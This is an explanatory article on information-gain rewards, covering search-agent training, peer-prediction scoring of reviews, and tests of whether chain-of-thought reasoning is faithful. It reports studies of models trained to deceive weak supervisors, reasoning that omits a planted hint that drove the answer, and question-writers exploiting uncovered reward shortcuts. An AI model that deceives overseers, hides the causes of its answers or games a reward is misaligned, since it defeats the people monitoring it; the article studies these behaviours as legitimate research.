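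Dr. Free starts from a chain of linked facts with a passage for each, and has a frozen model score every question:

gain = log P(answer | question, all passages) − highest log P(answer | question, shortcut)

The shortcuts are no documents, the starting passage alone, the results of a single search, and each passage in the chain by itself. Suppose the average log probability per token is −0.5 with all the passages, −3.0 with none and −0.7 with one particular passage. The documents seem to contribute 2.5 compared with no documents, but only 0.2 compared with the best shortcut. One passage is nearly enough, so the question earns little reward. Negative gains count as 0, and a smooth curve keeps the reward below 3.

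This baseline doesn't cancel, because it depends on the question, which the question-writing model is trained to produce. The model can raise its reward by wording questions so that the shortcuts don't help.

Search agents trained on the resulting questions averaged 37.5% on seven benchmarks, compared with 32.6% for Dr. Zero, using a 3-billion-parameter model. A fairer comparison keeps the fact chains and rewards difficulty instead, which gave 34.3%. Removing the shortcuts from the formula one kind at a time gave these results:

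| Shortcut removed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| Single search | 36.0% |
| No documents | 33.0% |
| Each passage alone | 32.1% |
| Starting passage | 31.6% |

Three of the four removals did worse than rewarding difficulty. Presumably the question-writer learned to exploit whichever shortcut the formula no longer covered.

Qian and colleagues also had a judging model try to answer 100 questions from each system using only a shortcut. It could answer 88% of Dr. Zero's questions from one part of the chain, but only 5% of Dr. Free's. With no documents, it could answer 17% of Dr. Zero's questions, 48% of those from the version that rewarded difficulty, and 5% of Dr. Free's. But the audit covers the same shortcuts as the reward, so it can't show whether other shortcuts remain.

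### Which baseline for which purpose?

Comparing a model's performance with documents to its performance without any measures the total effect of adding documents, including effects of length and layout. Using random documents as the baseline removes most of those effects. This baseline suits training a model to write queries, because any relevant result increases the reward. But a complicated series of searches can produce the same gain over random documents as searching for the question as written. The results of that simple search are a better baseline for deciding whether the extra searches were worthwhile.

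The best shortcut is the strictest of the four, provided the list includes the others. It suits question-writing, where the aim is to make every piece of evidence necessary. It would be a poor reward for answering ordinary questions, because one good document can settle many of them, and an agent that found that document would get no credit. The formula also takes the highest score, so a longer list of shortcuts makes it more likely that one will score well by accident and hide a real gain.

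### Hiding part of a picture

For pictures, the baseline can be the same picture with the relevant part hidden. *Evidence-RL* (2026) hides a region likely to contain the evidence and measures how much the log probability of the model's response drops. It compares this drop with the drops from hiding other regions of matching size. To hide a region, it replaces the model's internal representation of that region with an average of its surroundings, rather than painting over the picture.

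m = tanh[(drop for evidence region − mean drop for other regions) / standard deviation for other regions]

reward = correctness × ½ × [1 + tanh(m / 0.2)] + 0.1 × m

The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The other regions serve the same purpose as random documents, because hiding any part of a picture may disturb the model. Suppose their mean drop is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and correctness is either 1 or 0.

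| Drop for evidence region | m | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.76 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.76 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

*Evidence-RL* describes correctness as the dominant influence on training, but under its formula a correct answer in the bottom row scores lower than a wrong answer in the top row. This matters because the evidence regions may be wrong. They come from existing object labels, which nobody chose with the question in mind, so a model that looked at the right place could lose nearly all its reward.

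The method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on nine benchmarks from 61.2% to 67.1%, compared with 64.0% for the best rival, SophiaVL-R1. The largest gain was on FREAK, a test of fine visual detail, where accuracy rose from 12.2% to 26.4%. SophiaVL-R1 reached 24.2% on FREAK without hiding anything, so much of that gain may not require this kind of reward.

A model can also gather evidence from a picture in stages, for instance by cropping and enlarging it. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores the model's answer after it uses such a tool and subtracts the score of the answer it would have given before. A correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, so a tool call that corrects a mistake earns +2, and one that confirms a correct answer earns 0. The reasoning before the tool call also receives this credit, so an attempt can gain by starting out wrong. IGPO avoids this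 problem by crediting early turns with the total change. Feng and colleagues show that writing the final answer early brings no advantage, but this doesn't rule out an advantage from writing a wrong answer early.

### Penalising a correct answer

*DeFacto* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) penalises a model for answering correctly when the evidence is hidden. The model is trained on three versions of each picture: the original, one with the relevant region masked, and one with irrelevant regions masked. It should answer the question for the first and third versions, and say "Unknown" for the second. The third version stops it from learning to say "Unknown" whenever part of a picture is masked.

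When the relevant region is hidden, "Unknown" earns a reward and any other answer gets a penalty. A correct answer also gets a second, larger penalty. If the reward is 1 and the penalties are 0.5 and 1, "Unknown" scores 1, a wrong answer scores −0.5 and a correct answer scores −1.5.

The case for this is that a correct answer is the clearer sign of a shortcut. If the writing on a shirt is covered and the model still reports it correctly, the model has probably used something other than the writing. The same shortcut would earn full reward on the original picture, so rewarding only correct answers would strengthen it. People who ask what a sign says also generally want the model to read the sign, and a plausible guess would hide the fact that the model couldn't.

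The objection to the second penalty is that it teaches the model to withhold an answer it may know for a good reason. The penalty isn't needed to make "Unknown" the best choice, because without it "Unknown" already scores 1 and any guess scores −0.5. It adds a preference for wrong guesses over correct ones. DeFacto compares four responses at a time using group-relative advantages. If three guess wrongly and one answers correctly, the mean reward is −0.75, so the wrong guesses get advantages of +0.25 and the correct answer gets −0.75 (before scaling). Training then makes the wrong answers more likely. With only the first penalty, all four would score the same and the model would learn nothing from them. Earlier training on "Unknown" responses should make such groups less common, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

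The mask may also leave legitimate evidence visible. Automatic detectors choose which regions to mask, and a team's colours might identify a shirt even when its lettering is covered. A correct inference from the colours would get the largest penalty.

The results are mixed on whether the hidden-evidence rewards hurt performance on questions that need general knowledge. Adding them, together with a reward for selecting the right region, lowered accuracy on ScienceQA from 85.9% to 83.6%. That fits the objection, since general knowledge helps with science questions. But accuracy rose from 56.9% to 61.7% on OKVQA, which is designed to require outside knowledge, and also rose on the other four benchmarks in the comparison. None of these tests removes only the second penalty, so its separate effect remains unknown.

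The trained model answered "Unknown" 64.1% of the time when the evidence was masked, compared with 46.1% for the better of two rival models. Xu and colleagues conclude that its correct answers depend on the picture, but it still gave an answer in more than a third of these cases. A model can also learn to refuse without learning to use the picture. It will then score lower on a blind test even if it uses pictures no more than before, and subtracting that lower score from its score with pictures will make its use of them look better than it is.

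## How can reports be scored for what they add when no correct answer is known?

The rewards for search agents all relied on a known correct answer. A restaurant review or a referee's report on a research paper has no correct answer to compare it with, but other people have often reviewed the same restaurant or paper, and their reports can be used instead.

Paying reviewers for agreeing with one another discourages unusual reports. A customer who gets bad service from a seller with an excellent record still expects the next customer to be happy, so she would earn more by hiding her bad experience. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed a payment method called peer prediction that avoids this problem. A central system uses one reviewer's report to forecast what a second reviewer will say, then pays the first reviewer according to the probability that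 the forecast gave to the second reviewer's actual report.

### Two reviewers and one product

In an example from a 2004 draft, Miller and colleagues suppose that half of all products are high quality and half are low quality. Reviewers have a good experience with 85% of the high-quality products and 45% of the low-quality ones, or 65% overall. If the first reviewer's experience was good, the second reviewer has a 71% chance of a good one. If the first reviewer's experience was bad, the chance is still 54%.

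A reviewer who had a bad experience still expects a 54% chance that the second reviewer will say "good", so a reward for agreement would tempt her to say "good" too. Peer prediction instead uses her report to forecast the second reviewer's, and scores her by the log of the probability it gave to the second reviewer's actual report. If she honestly says "bad", the system also forecasts a 54% chance of "good", and her score averages −0.69. If she says "good", the forecast rises to 71%, which she knows is too high, and her average falls to −0.76. She does best by being honest, as long as she expects the second reviewer to be honest too.

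Subtracting the log probability of the second report without the first gives the familiar log ratio:

score = log P(second report | first report) − log P(second report)

| First report | Second reviewer says "good" | Second reviewer says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | +0.090 | −0.193 |
| "Bad" | −0.193 | +0.283 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

An empty report leaves the forecast at 65%, so it scores zero. Someone who always says "good" without trying the product averages −0.009. Two honest reviewers both say "good" 46.25% of the time, disagree 37.5% of the time and both say "bad" 16.25% of the time, so their average score is

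0.4625 × 0.090 − 0.375 × 0.193 + 0.1625 × 0.283 = 0.015

This average is the mutual information between the two reports. Garbling or padding a report can't increase it, because changing a report without learning more about the product can't add information about the second report.

The subtracted term depends only on the second report, so it doesn't affect what a reviewer acting alone should say, but it can affect what two reviewers gain by colluding. If both always say "bad" and the system keeps using the same forecasts, each scores 0.283 per product, almost 19 times the honest average. Without the subtraction, the best joint lie would be "good", which scores −0.34 against an honest average of −0.63. The system can remove the gain from collusion by updating its forecasts to match how people actually report. If everyone says "bad", the updated system predicts "bad" with or without the first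 report, and the log ratio is zero.

### Letting a language model make the forecast

The original method requires all these probabilities in advance. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) avoids this by asking people to predict one another's answers and rewarding answers that are more common than the group predicted. Other methods compare two people's reports on several similar items. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) proves that a fixed sample of three or fewer pairs of reports can't give an unbiased estimate of any useful measure of mutual information. Neither approach suits written reviews, because hardly any two reviews are the same and nobody can state a probability for every possible text.

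A language model can supply those probabilities. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) first have another model rewrite two reviews in a common format, so that a reviewer gets less credit for sharing the other's wording. They then put the first review in the prompt and add up the log probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in the second.

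A shallow review can still help the forecast. If it reveals only that the paper proposes a machine-learning algorithm, words such as "training" and "loss function" become more likely in the second review. Lu and colleagues therefore have a second version that also puts a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract, in the prompt. Their main scores leave out the subtraction, since it doesn't change a reviewer's incentives. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, put it back because they want to measure how much a review adds. They call their score GEM, and the version with a synopsis is

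GEM-S = log P(second review | first review, synopsis) − log P(second review | synopsis)

Suppose the second review has these log probabilities:

| | No first review | First review based on the abstract | Careful first review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract not in the prompt | −500 | −475 | −460 |
| Abstract in the prompt | −470 | −469 | −452 |

GEM gives 25 to the shallow review, whose writer read only the abstract, and 40 to the careful one. GEM-S lowers these scores to 1 and 18.

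### Tests on peer reviews

Lu and colleagues tested their scores on 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. In 500 trials, they replaced a human review with one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and recorded how far the score fell. For GPT-3.5, it fell by 10.0 without the abstract and 9.2 with it. For GPT-4, it fell by 2.9 without the abstract and 5.4 with it.

The drops varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 without the abstract and 15 with it. They roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that the human review scored higher than GPT-4's about 56% of the time without the abstract and 64% with it. That may be enough to reward effort over many reviews, but not to judge a single review reliably. The test also assumes that the human reviews were better.

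For a more independent check, Xu and colleagues used about 180 student reviews of project proposals that an instructor had graded A, B or C. The first results column below gives the rank correlation with those grades. The other columns use ICLR 2023 reviews and show how many standard deviations the average score changed after an alteration that should not have raised it.

| Scoring method | Correlation with grades | Review written from the abstract alone | Rephrased by GPT-4o | Padded with empty sentences |
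|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.54 | +0.72 | +0.19 | +0.11 |
| GEM | 0.43 | −0.19 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| GEM-S | 0.48 | −0.57 | −0.05 | −0.07 |

GPT-4o's scores agreed most closely with the instructor's, but they were higher for reviews by a model that had seen only the abstract than for reviews by people who had the whole paper. GEM was much better at catching the abstract-only reviews when its baseline included the abstract.

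The choice of synopsis can also change whether language models or human reviewers score higher. With GEM, or with only the abstract as synopsis, several large language models outscored human reviewers. When the synopsis also listed the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviewers scored highest. Xu and colleagues suspect that people don't bother to repeat points the authors have already made, while language models do.

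GEM is easier to manipulate than these results suggested. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, retested it on reviews, summaries and answers to questions. In 7 of 30 tests, its average score rose after a rewrite that should have added nothing, such as a change of tone. Language models acting as judges did far worse, with scores rising in 18 to 26 of the tests. On ICLR 2026 papers, GEM without a synopsis also did not give lower scores to reviews written from the abstract alone.

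The retest introduced a replacement method whose scores none of the 30 rewrites inflated. It splits the second review into separate statements, asks a language model whether the first review supports each one, and subtracts the support for statements from a review of a different paper, much as IG-Search subtracts the effect of random documents. A similar method that compares whole reviews also passed all 30 tests, but it missed 15 of 37 cases in which the researchers had removed or corrupted information. Passing the 30 tests therefore means little by itself, because an insensitive score is also hard to inflate. The statement method missed only 3 of the 37 cases, but it was less accurate than the judges. Its correlation with human ratings of summaries was 0.21, compared with 0.40 to 0.48 for theirs.

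### Weak models scoring stronger ones

Peer prediction might also help people supervise AI models whose answers they can't check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer the same question and use a separate model, the expert, to score the answers. For each answer, the score is

sum over the answers t and the experts of [log P(t | this answer) − log P(t)]

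The expert first gets three earlier questions with both models' answers, so it can learn how the two tend to respond. It only has to detect whether one answer makes another easier to predict, which doesn't require solving the problem.

The training experiment used 37,079 questions with the correct answers withheld. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about a sixtieth of Llama's size and had no extra training. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a model rate the answers directly, even a model with 7 billion parameters.

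The setup was favourable, because four copies of Llama wrote the answers and only one had instructions to deceive. Also, as published, the main algorithm scores every answer against the same full set, so the subtracted terms add up to the same total for each answer and don't affect the ranking.

In another test, Qiu and colleagues paired an honest copy of a model with a deceptive copy. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the honest copy scored higher, compared with 50% for guessing.

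| Expert | Qwen2.5-7B answering | Qwen2.5-3B answering | Qwen2.5-1.5B answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5 | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9 | 75.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3 | 54.2 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1 | 74.6 | 80.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.3 | 65.3 | 67.1 |

From a wider set of experiments, they conclude that peer prediction resists deception better as the size gap between the expert and the answering models grows, and that it works even when the answering models are over 100 times larger. Direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. They suggest that a larger gap helps peer prediction because a weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so it relies more on the answer it is shown, and a misleading answer makes its prediction worse. The table supports the finding that very small experts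 can work, but gives only mixed support to the idea that smaller is better, since Qwen2.5-7B did nearly as well as the small experts and Qwen2.5-3B did far worse.

A score can detect deliberate deception without identifying correct answers. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.10 with the 135-million-parameter expert and 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter one, but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, meaning that higher-scoring answers were more often wrong with the largest expert. The answers might add little information for an expert that can already solve the problem, but that would explain a correlation near zero, not a negative one. When a 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly, the correlation was 0.24.

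*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related training signal that needs no separate set of honest answers. Several models respond in turn, and the log ratio measures how informative each response is about the group's combined answer.

### When the scores go wrong

In Qiu and colleagues' theory, honest reporting is the equilibrium with the highest reward, but the proof assumes that all participants share the same prior and that the expert learns how they are reporting. The experts in the experiments were frozen, so they couldn't learn this. With Mistral 7B as the expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. SmolLM-360M favored honest answers more reliably, but its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. The participants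 weren't coordinating, so collusion could make the results worse.

Reviewers can also coordinate without agreeing to. If they all judge a paper by its abstract, their reports will predict one another well, and nobody needs to read further. *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* shows that this problem is unavoidable whenever people can coordinate on signals that take little effort to obtain, and considers checking some reports against the truth. Adding a synopsis to the baseline discounts the signals it covers, but not others.

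For short answers, some methods use a score that gives nothing for always saying the same thing. In the product example, it would start from the determinant

P(both "good") × P(both "bad") − P("good", "bad") × P("bad", "good")

This is 0.04 for honest reviewers and 0 if both always say "bad". *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* applies a determinant-based score to language models without training them. The score doesn't stop colluders who vary their answers together.

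Shared mistakes are a problem even when reporters are honest, because the score measures what reports have in common with each other, not with the truth. Lu and colleagues give the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which most people get wrong. Prelec's rule can help if the people who know the right answer also expect others to make the common mistake. If 35% say "no" but the group predicted that only 20% would, "no" is the surprisingly common answer and gets the higher score. If nobody knows the capital, comparing reports won't reveal it. Xu and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o wrote all the reference reviews, GEM might rank GPT-4o first, so at least some references need to contain original human judgement.

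The forecasts may be poor. Lu and colleagues prove that an honest, careful report outscores an empty one by at least the mutual information minus the forecasting error. In the product example, the mutual information is only 0.015. Forecasting a 60% chance of a second good experience when the true figure is 71% gives an error of 0.027, so the honest report is no longer guaranteed to score higher.

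Qiu and colleagues propose handling differing beliefs with a large and varied pool of participants and experts. For four-option questions, if both of their theorem's limits on how much beliefs can vary are 1, it takes about 1,470 participants and as many experts to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no one gains more than 0.1 by lying. Smaller pools may work, but the training experiment had four participants and one expert. A more practical suggestion is to try several experts on a few questions with known answers and keep the best.

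Finally, a true report can earn nothing if it doesn't help predict anyone else's. If only one reviewer has noticed a flaw in a proof, mentioning it may not make the other reviews easier to predict. In a talk with the same title as their paper, Qiu, Carroll and Allen suggest using a large, diverse group, as they do for collusion, so that nobody can be sure of being the only one who knows something. They describe both answers as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

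A report that everyone expected also scores low, even if the reviewer worked hard to confirm it. Under GEM-S, a referee who spends a week checking that a theorem in the abstract is correct may score no better than one who assumed it was. None of these studies offers a solution. This problem may partly explain why, in Qiu and colleagues' results, average scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 across sets of mathematics questions but −0.56 for general knowledge.

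## Does the written reasoning change the answer?

Researchers use a comparison like the one in peer prediction to test a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. They remove or alter the reasoning, keep the question the same, and check whether the answer changes.

People read a model's reasoning to find out how it reached an answer and whether anything went wrong. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes the process behind the answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so most tests check only whether the answer depends on the written reasoning at all, which is a weaker condition.

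### Four ways to tamper with the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Its reasoning usually ran to between three and six sentences. One question says that 30% of a fictional people own a TV and that 24% of those owners have at least four, and asks what share of the people have at least four (7.2%). The researchers tampered with the reasoning in four ways:

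- Early answering cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and asks for an answer at once. If the answer already matches the final one, the remaining sentences didn't change it.
- Adding mistakes puts an error into one sentence and lets the model continue from there. In the TV example, 24% became 20%. The model then worked out 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%.
- Filler tokens replace all the reasoning with rows of dots. This checks whether the model benefits only from the extra computation that a longer text allows.
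- Paraphrasing has another model, which hasn't seen the question, reword the start of the reasoning. This checks whether the exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss.

The dots didn't raise accuracy, and rewording made almost no difference. So for this model, neither extra computation alone nor a code hidden in the wording explains why reasoning helped. Both results are from 2023 and may not hold for current models, which developers train to reason at much greater length.

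Early answering gives a curve of how often the model's answer matches its final one as it gets more of its reasoning. The area over this curve is 1 minus the average agreement. Suppose the answers agree 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time at four evenly spaced cuts. The average agreement is 70%, so the area is 0.30. An area of 0 means the model would have given the same answer at every cut. Lanham and colleagues calculate the area separately for reasoning of each length and then average, giving common lengths more weight.

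| Benchmark | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area, early answering | Area, added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
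| ARC Challenge | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the last three benchmarks. Lanham and colleagues were surprised that the area was only weakly related to how much reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA has the second-largest area, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only one point. The area closely follows the accuracy without reasoning. The table is sorted by that accuracy, and the early-answering area falls with each row except for a difference of 0.01 at TruthfulQA.

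To compare models of different sizes, they used a measure that needs less compute, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight benchmarks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. They concluded that larger models' reasoning is less faithful on most of these tasks.

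### Is it unfaithful to know the answer already?

High accuracy limits how often the answer can change. On ARC Easy, the model got 4% of the questions wrong without reasoning and 4% wrong with it. Two different answers to one question can't both be right, so the answers could differ on at most 8% of the questions. On AQuA, the error rates were 72% and 57%, so accuracy sets no such limit. A strong model on an easy test will therefore look unfaithful by this measure, however it produces its answers.

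Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison on three families of open models. The more capable models again changed their answers less often as they grew. The turning point came at about 1 billion parameters in one family and somewhere below 7 billion in another, so it wasn't always at 13 billion.

Some very weak models also kept their answers, because they tended to choose the same letter whatever the question. Bentham and colleagues therefore divided the share of unchanged answers by the share of questions on which a model picks the same letter after the options change order. The corrected measure tracked accuracy closely, with an R² of 0.74 (where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). They argue that this close link to accuracy makes it a doubtful measure of faithfulness.

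The conclusion seems right, but part of that 0.74 comes from the correction, which divides how often a model keeps its answer by how often it repeats its letter when the options are reordered. On a test with four options, a model that always picks A does both every time, so it scores 1. A model that guesses at random does both a quarter of the time and also scores 1. A perfect model always keeps its answer, but it follows the correct option to its new place and repeats its letter only about a quarter of the time, so it scores about 4. The correction itself therefore raises the scores of accurate models. Without it, R² was only 0.025, perhaps because the weak models' habits obscured any relationship. The limit on ARC Easy is better evidence of the problem because it needs no correction.

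If a model gives the same answer without its reasoning, concluding that the reasoning is unfaithful requires two further assumptions. The first is that the reasoning couldn't have changed the answer. But a model might guess B when it has to answer at once and also reach B by working through the problem. If the working had led to C, it might have answered C. Adding mistakes to the reasoning tests this assumption more directly than removing the reasoning does, and always gives a larger area in the table above.

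The second assumption, that reasoning written after the answer is settled must misdescribe where the answer came from, is questionable. Someone who remembers that 12 × 12 is 144 can still write out 120 + 24. That sum is a good reason to believe the answer, and it would be odd to call it deceptive, even though she didn't use it to get the answer. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may similarly hold the information from the intermediate steps in their weights and use it without writing them down. Lanham and colleagues themselves accept that reasoning can be faithful even if the answer came first.

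A model can be right to ignore its written reasoning. If it knows the answer and someone plants an error in the reasoning, a user would probably still want the correct answer, but giving it would lower the model's score on the added-mistakes test.

These objections are much weaker when a model can't do the task without reasoning. An unchanged answer would then be surprising, because the model should be using its reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether tasks needed reasoning by training models to do them with and without it. They used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, each of 40 puzzle tasks, and trained separate copies to answer immediately. On tasks where the written reasoning ended up hard to follow and had little effect on the answer, the copies that answered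 immediately did about 5 points better on average. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an advantage of 18 points. Low scores for the reasoning's clarity and effect in the first group were therefore a fair sign that the model didn't need to reason, but little evidence of whether it was hiding anything.

Accuracy also distorts tests that start from human judgements, but in the opposite direction. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) used reasoning samples that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and 69% of the unfaithful ones ended in a wrong answer. A score based only on whether the answer was wrong ranked an unfaithful sample above a faithful one 69.6% of the time, at least as often as any purpose-built measure they tried. A language model that read and judged the reasoning reached 78.2%.

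On wrong answers alone, none of the measures did detectably better than guessing, but the judge still scored 67.9%. So right answers tend to look unfaithful when the test is whether the answer changes, while human readers tend to judge wrong answers unfaithful. Perhaps the readers were partly noticing bad arguments, though a bad argument can still accurately describe how a model reached a bad answer.

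### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

More recent studies look for the answer in the model's activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, recorded the activations of five small models just before they began to reason about yes/no questions. For each model, they averaged the activations for questions it went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no". The difference is a direction in activation space that serves as a probe, a simple detector for one piece of information. The further a new question's activations lie in that direction, the more likely the model is to answer "yes".

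The table shows how often the probe ranked a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, where guessing would score 0.50.

| Task | Lowest of five models | Highest of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Judging whether a sports report is plausible | 0.808 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 |

The probe must have predicted the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Gemma 2 9B answered 87.8% of the anachronism questions correctly, so even a perfect detector of correct answers would predict the model's own answers with a score of only about 0.88. The probe scored 0.999. It did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped most and the model presumably had to work out the answer as it wrote.

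Written reasoning can change a model's answer even when a probe can predict that answer. Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, and in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task no more than 20% of the answers changed, so the models mostly didn't need the reasoning to answer. But when the reasoning was replaced with an argument for the wrong answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time on the anachronism task, where the probes were nearly perfect.

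The researchers next added the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote. This reversed its answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In one case, a model that had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible now wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases the stated facts stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed from them. The researchers also changed the activations while the model was writing its final answer, so some of the reversals may come from a direct effect on that answer. In one reasoning model, the probes predicted answers with some success, but adding the direction seldom reversed them.

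*Reasoning Theater*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares three ways of guessing the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS-120B partway through its reasoning: a probe on the activations, a prompt that forces an immediate answer, and another language model that reads only the text so far. On MMLU, the first two often worked from the start, while the third worked only once the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has much harder science questions, all three started with low accuracy and improved together.

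The difference between the benchmarks fits the idea that models write out reasoning they don't need when a question is easy. Goodfire also stopped the reasoning whenever the probe was 95% confident. For DeepSeek-R1, this saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy. The small loss on MMLU means that a little of the reasoning that seemed unnecessary corrected mistakes.

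Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, checked at each reasoning step whether nine open models had committed to the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text. They counted a model as committed once a reading of its inner layers gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the inner probability hardly moved while the model kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps changed final accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is good evidence that much of that text wasn't needed.

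But the reasoning as a whole can still be useful when agreement is poor. If a model solves a problem by the third written step but doesn't state the result until the fifth, agreement will be poor between those steps. Li and colleagues found that agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy more.

Whether reasoning changes a model's answer also depends on the model's training. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared answers before and after reasoning, mostly on questions where reasoning helps little. Ordinary assistant models changed their answer 25% of the time and reasoning models 24% of the time. Distilled models, which learn from text written by a stronger reasoning model, changed theirs 65% of the time, often from wrong to right.

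### Tests with a planted hint

All these tests ask whether the reasoning affects the answer. A hint test instead checks whether the reasoning mentions something known to have affected it. The evidence is now a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor indicates that the answer is 32", and the baseline is the same prompt without the hint. If the answer switches to the hinted one, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should say so:

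acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

A model can switch to the hinted answer after the baseline run without having used the hint. On a four-option question, a model that changes its answer at random will pick the hinted option a third of the time. If the hint is correct, the model may also have solved the problem itself on the second try. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) avoids both problems by giving wrong hints on open-ended questions that the model had answered correctly. On 27 kinds of puzzle, Gemma-3-4B acknowledged 20.2% of the hints it followed. It acknowledged 49.7% of those presented as coming from unauthorised access, but only 6.9% of those presented as the user's own opinion.

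The measured acknowledgement rate depends heavily on which text the test covers and what counts as an acknowledgement. *Lie to Me* (2026) searched reasoning models' private working and their answers to the user for keywords, and found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the workings but only 28.6% of the answers, so someone who reads only the answers would miss most of the mentions. But a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. When Yu, Chen and colleagues replaced their judging model with a strict keyword search, which ignored vague phrases such as "the provided information", Gemma's rate fell from 20.2% to 12.1%.

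Leading models still follow some wrong hints, but many of their developers publish only a summary of the reasoning. The full reasoning may therefore mention a hint that the summary leaves out.

Hint tests and early answering can also give opposite results for the same reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that in some distilled models, the probability of the hinted answer rose step by step through reasoning that never mentioned the hint. The reasoning was leading the model to its answer but left out the main cause, which was the hint. With the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the hinted answer was already probable before the reasoning began and stayed so, even when the model acknowledged the hint. Early answering would count the first kind of reasoning as faithful and the second as unfaithful, and a hint test would do the reverse.

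Planted hints are artificial, and passing the test for two or three types of hint is only weak evidence that a model's reasoning would mention other influences. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar omissions with ordinary prompts. Some models lean towards "yes" or "no" on a type of question, so they may give the same answer to "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and then justify each with plausible reasons. The reversed question serves as the baseline, so this test needs no planted hint.

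### When the tests become rewards

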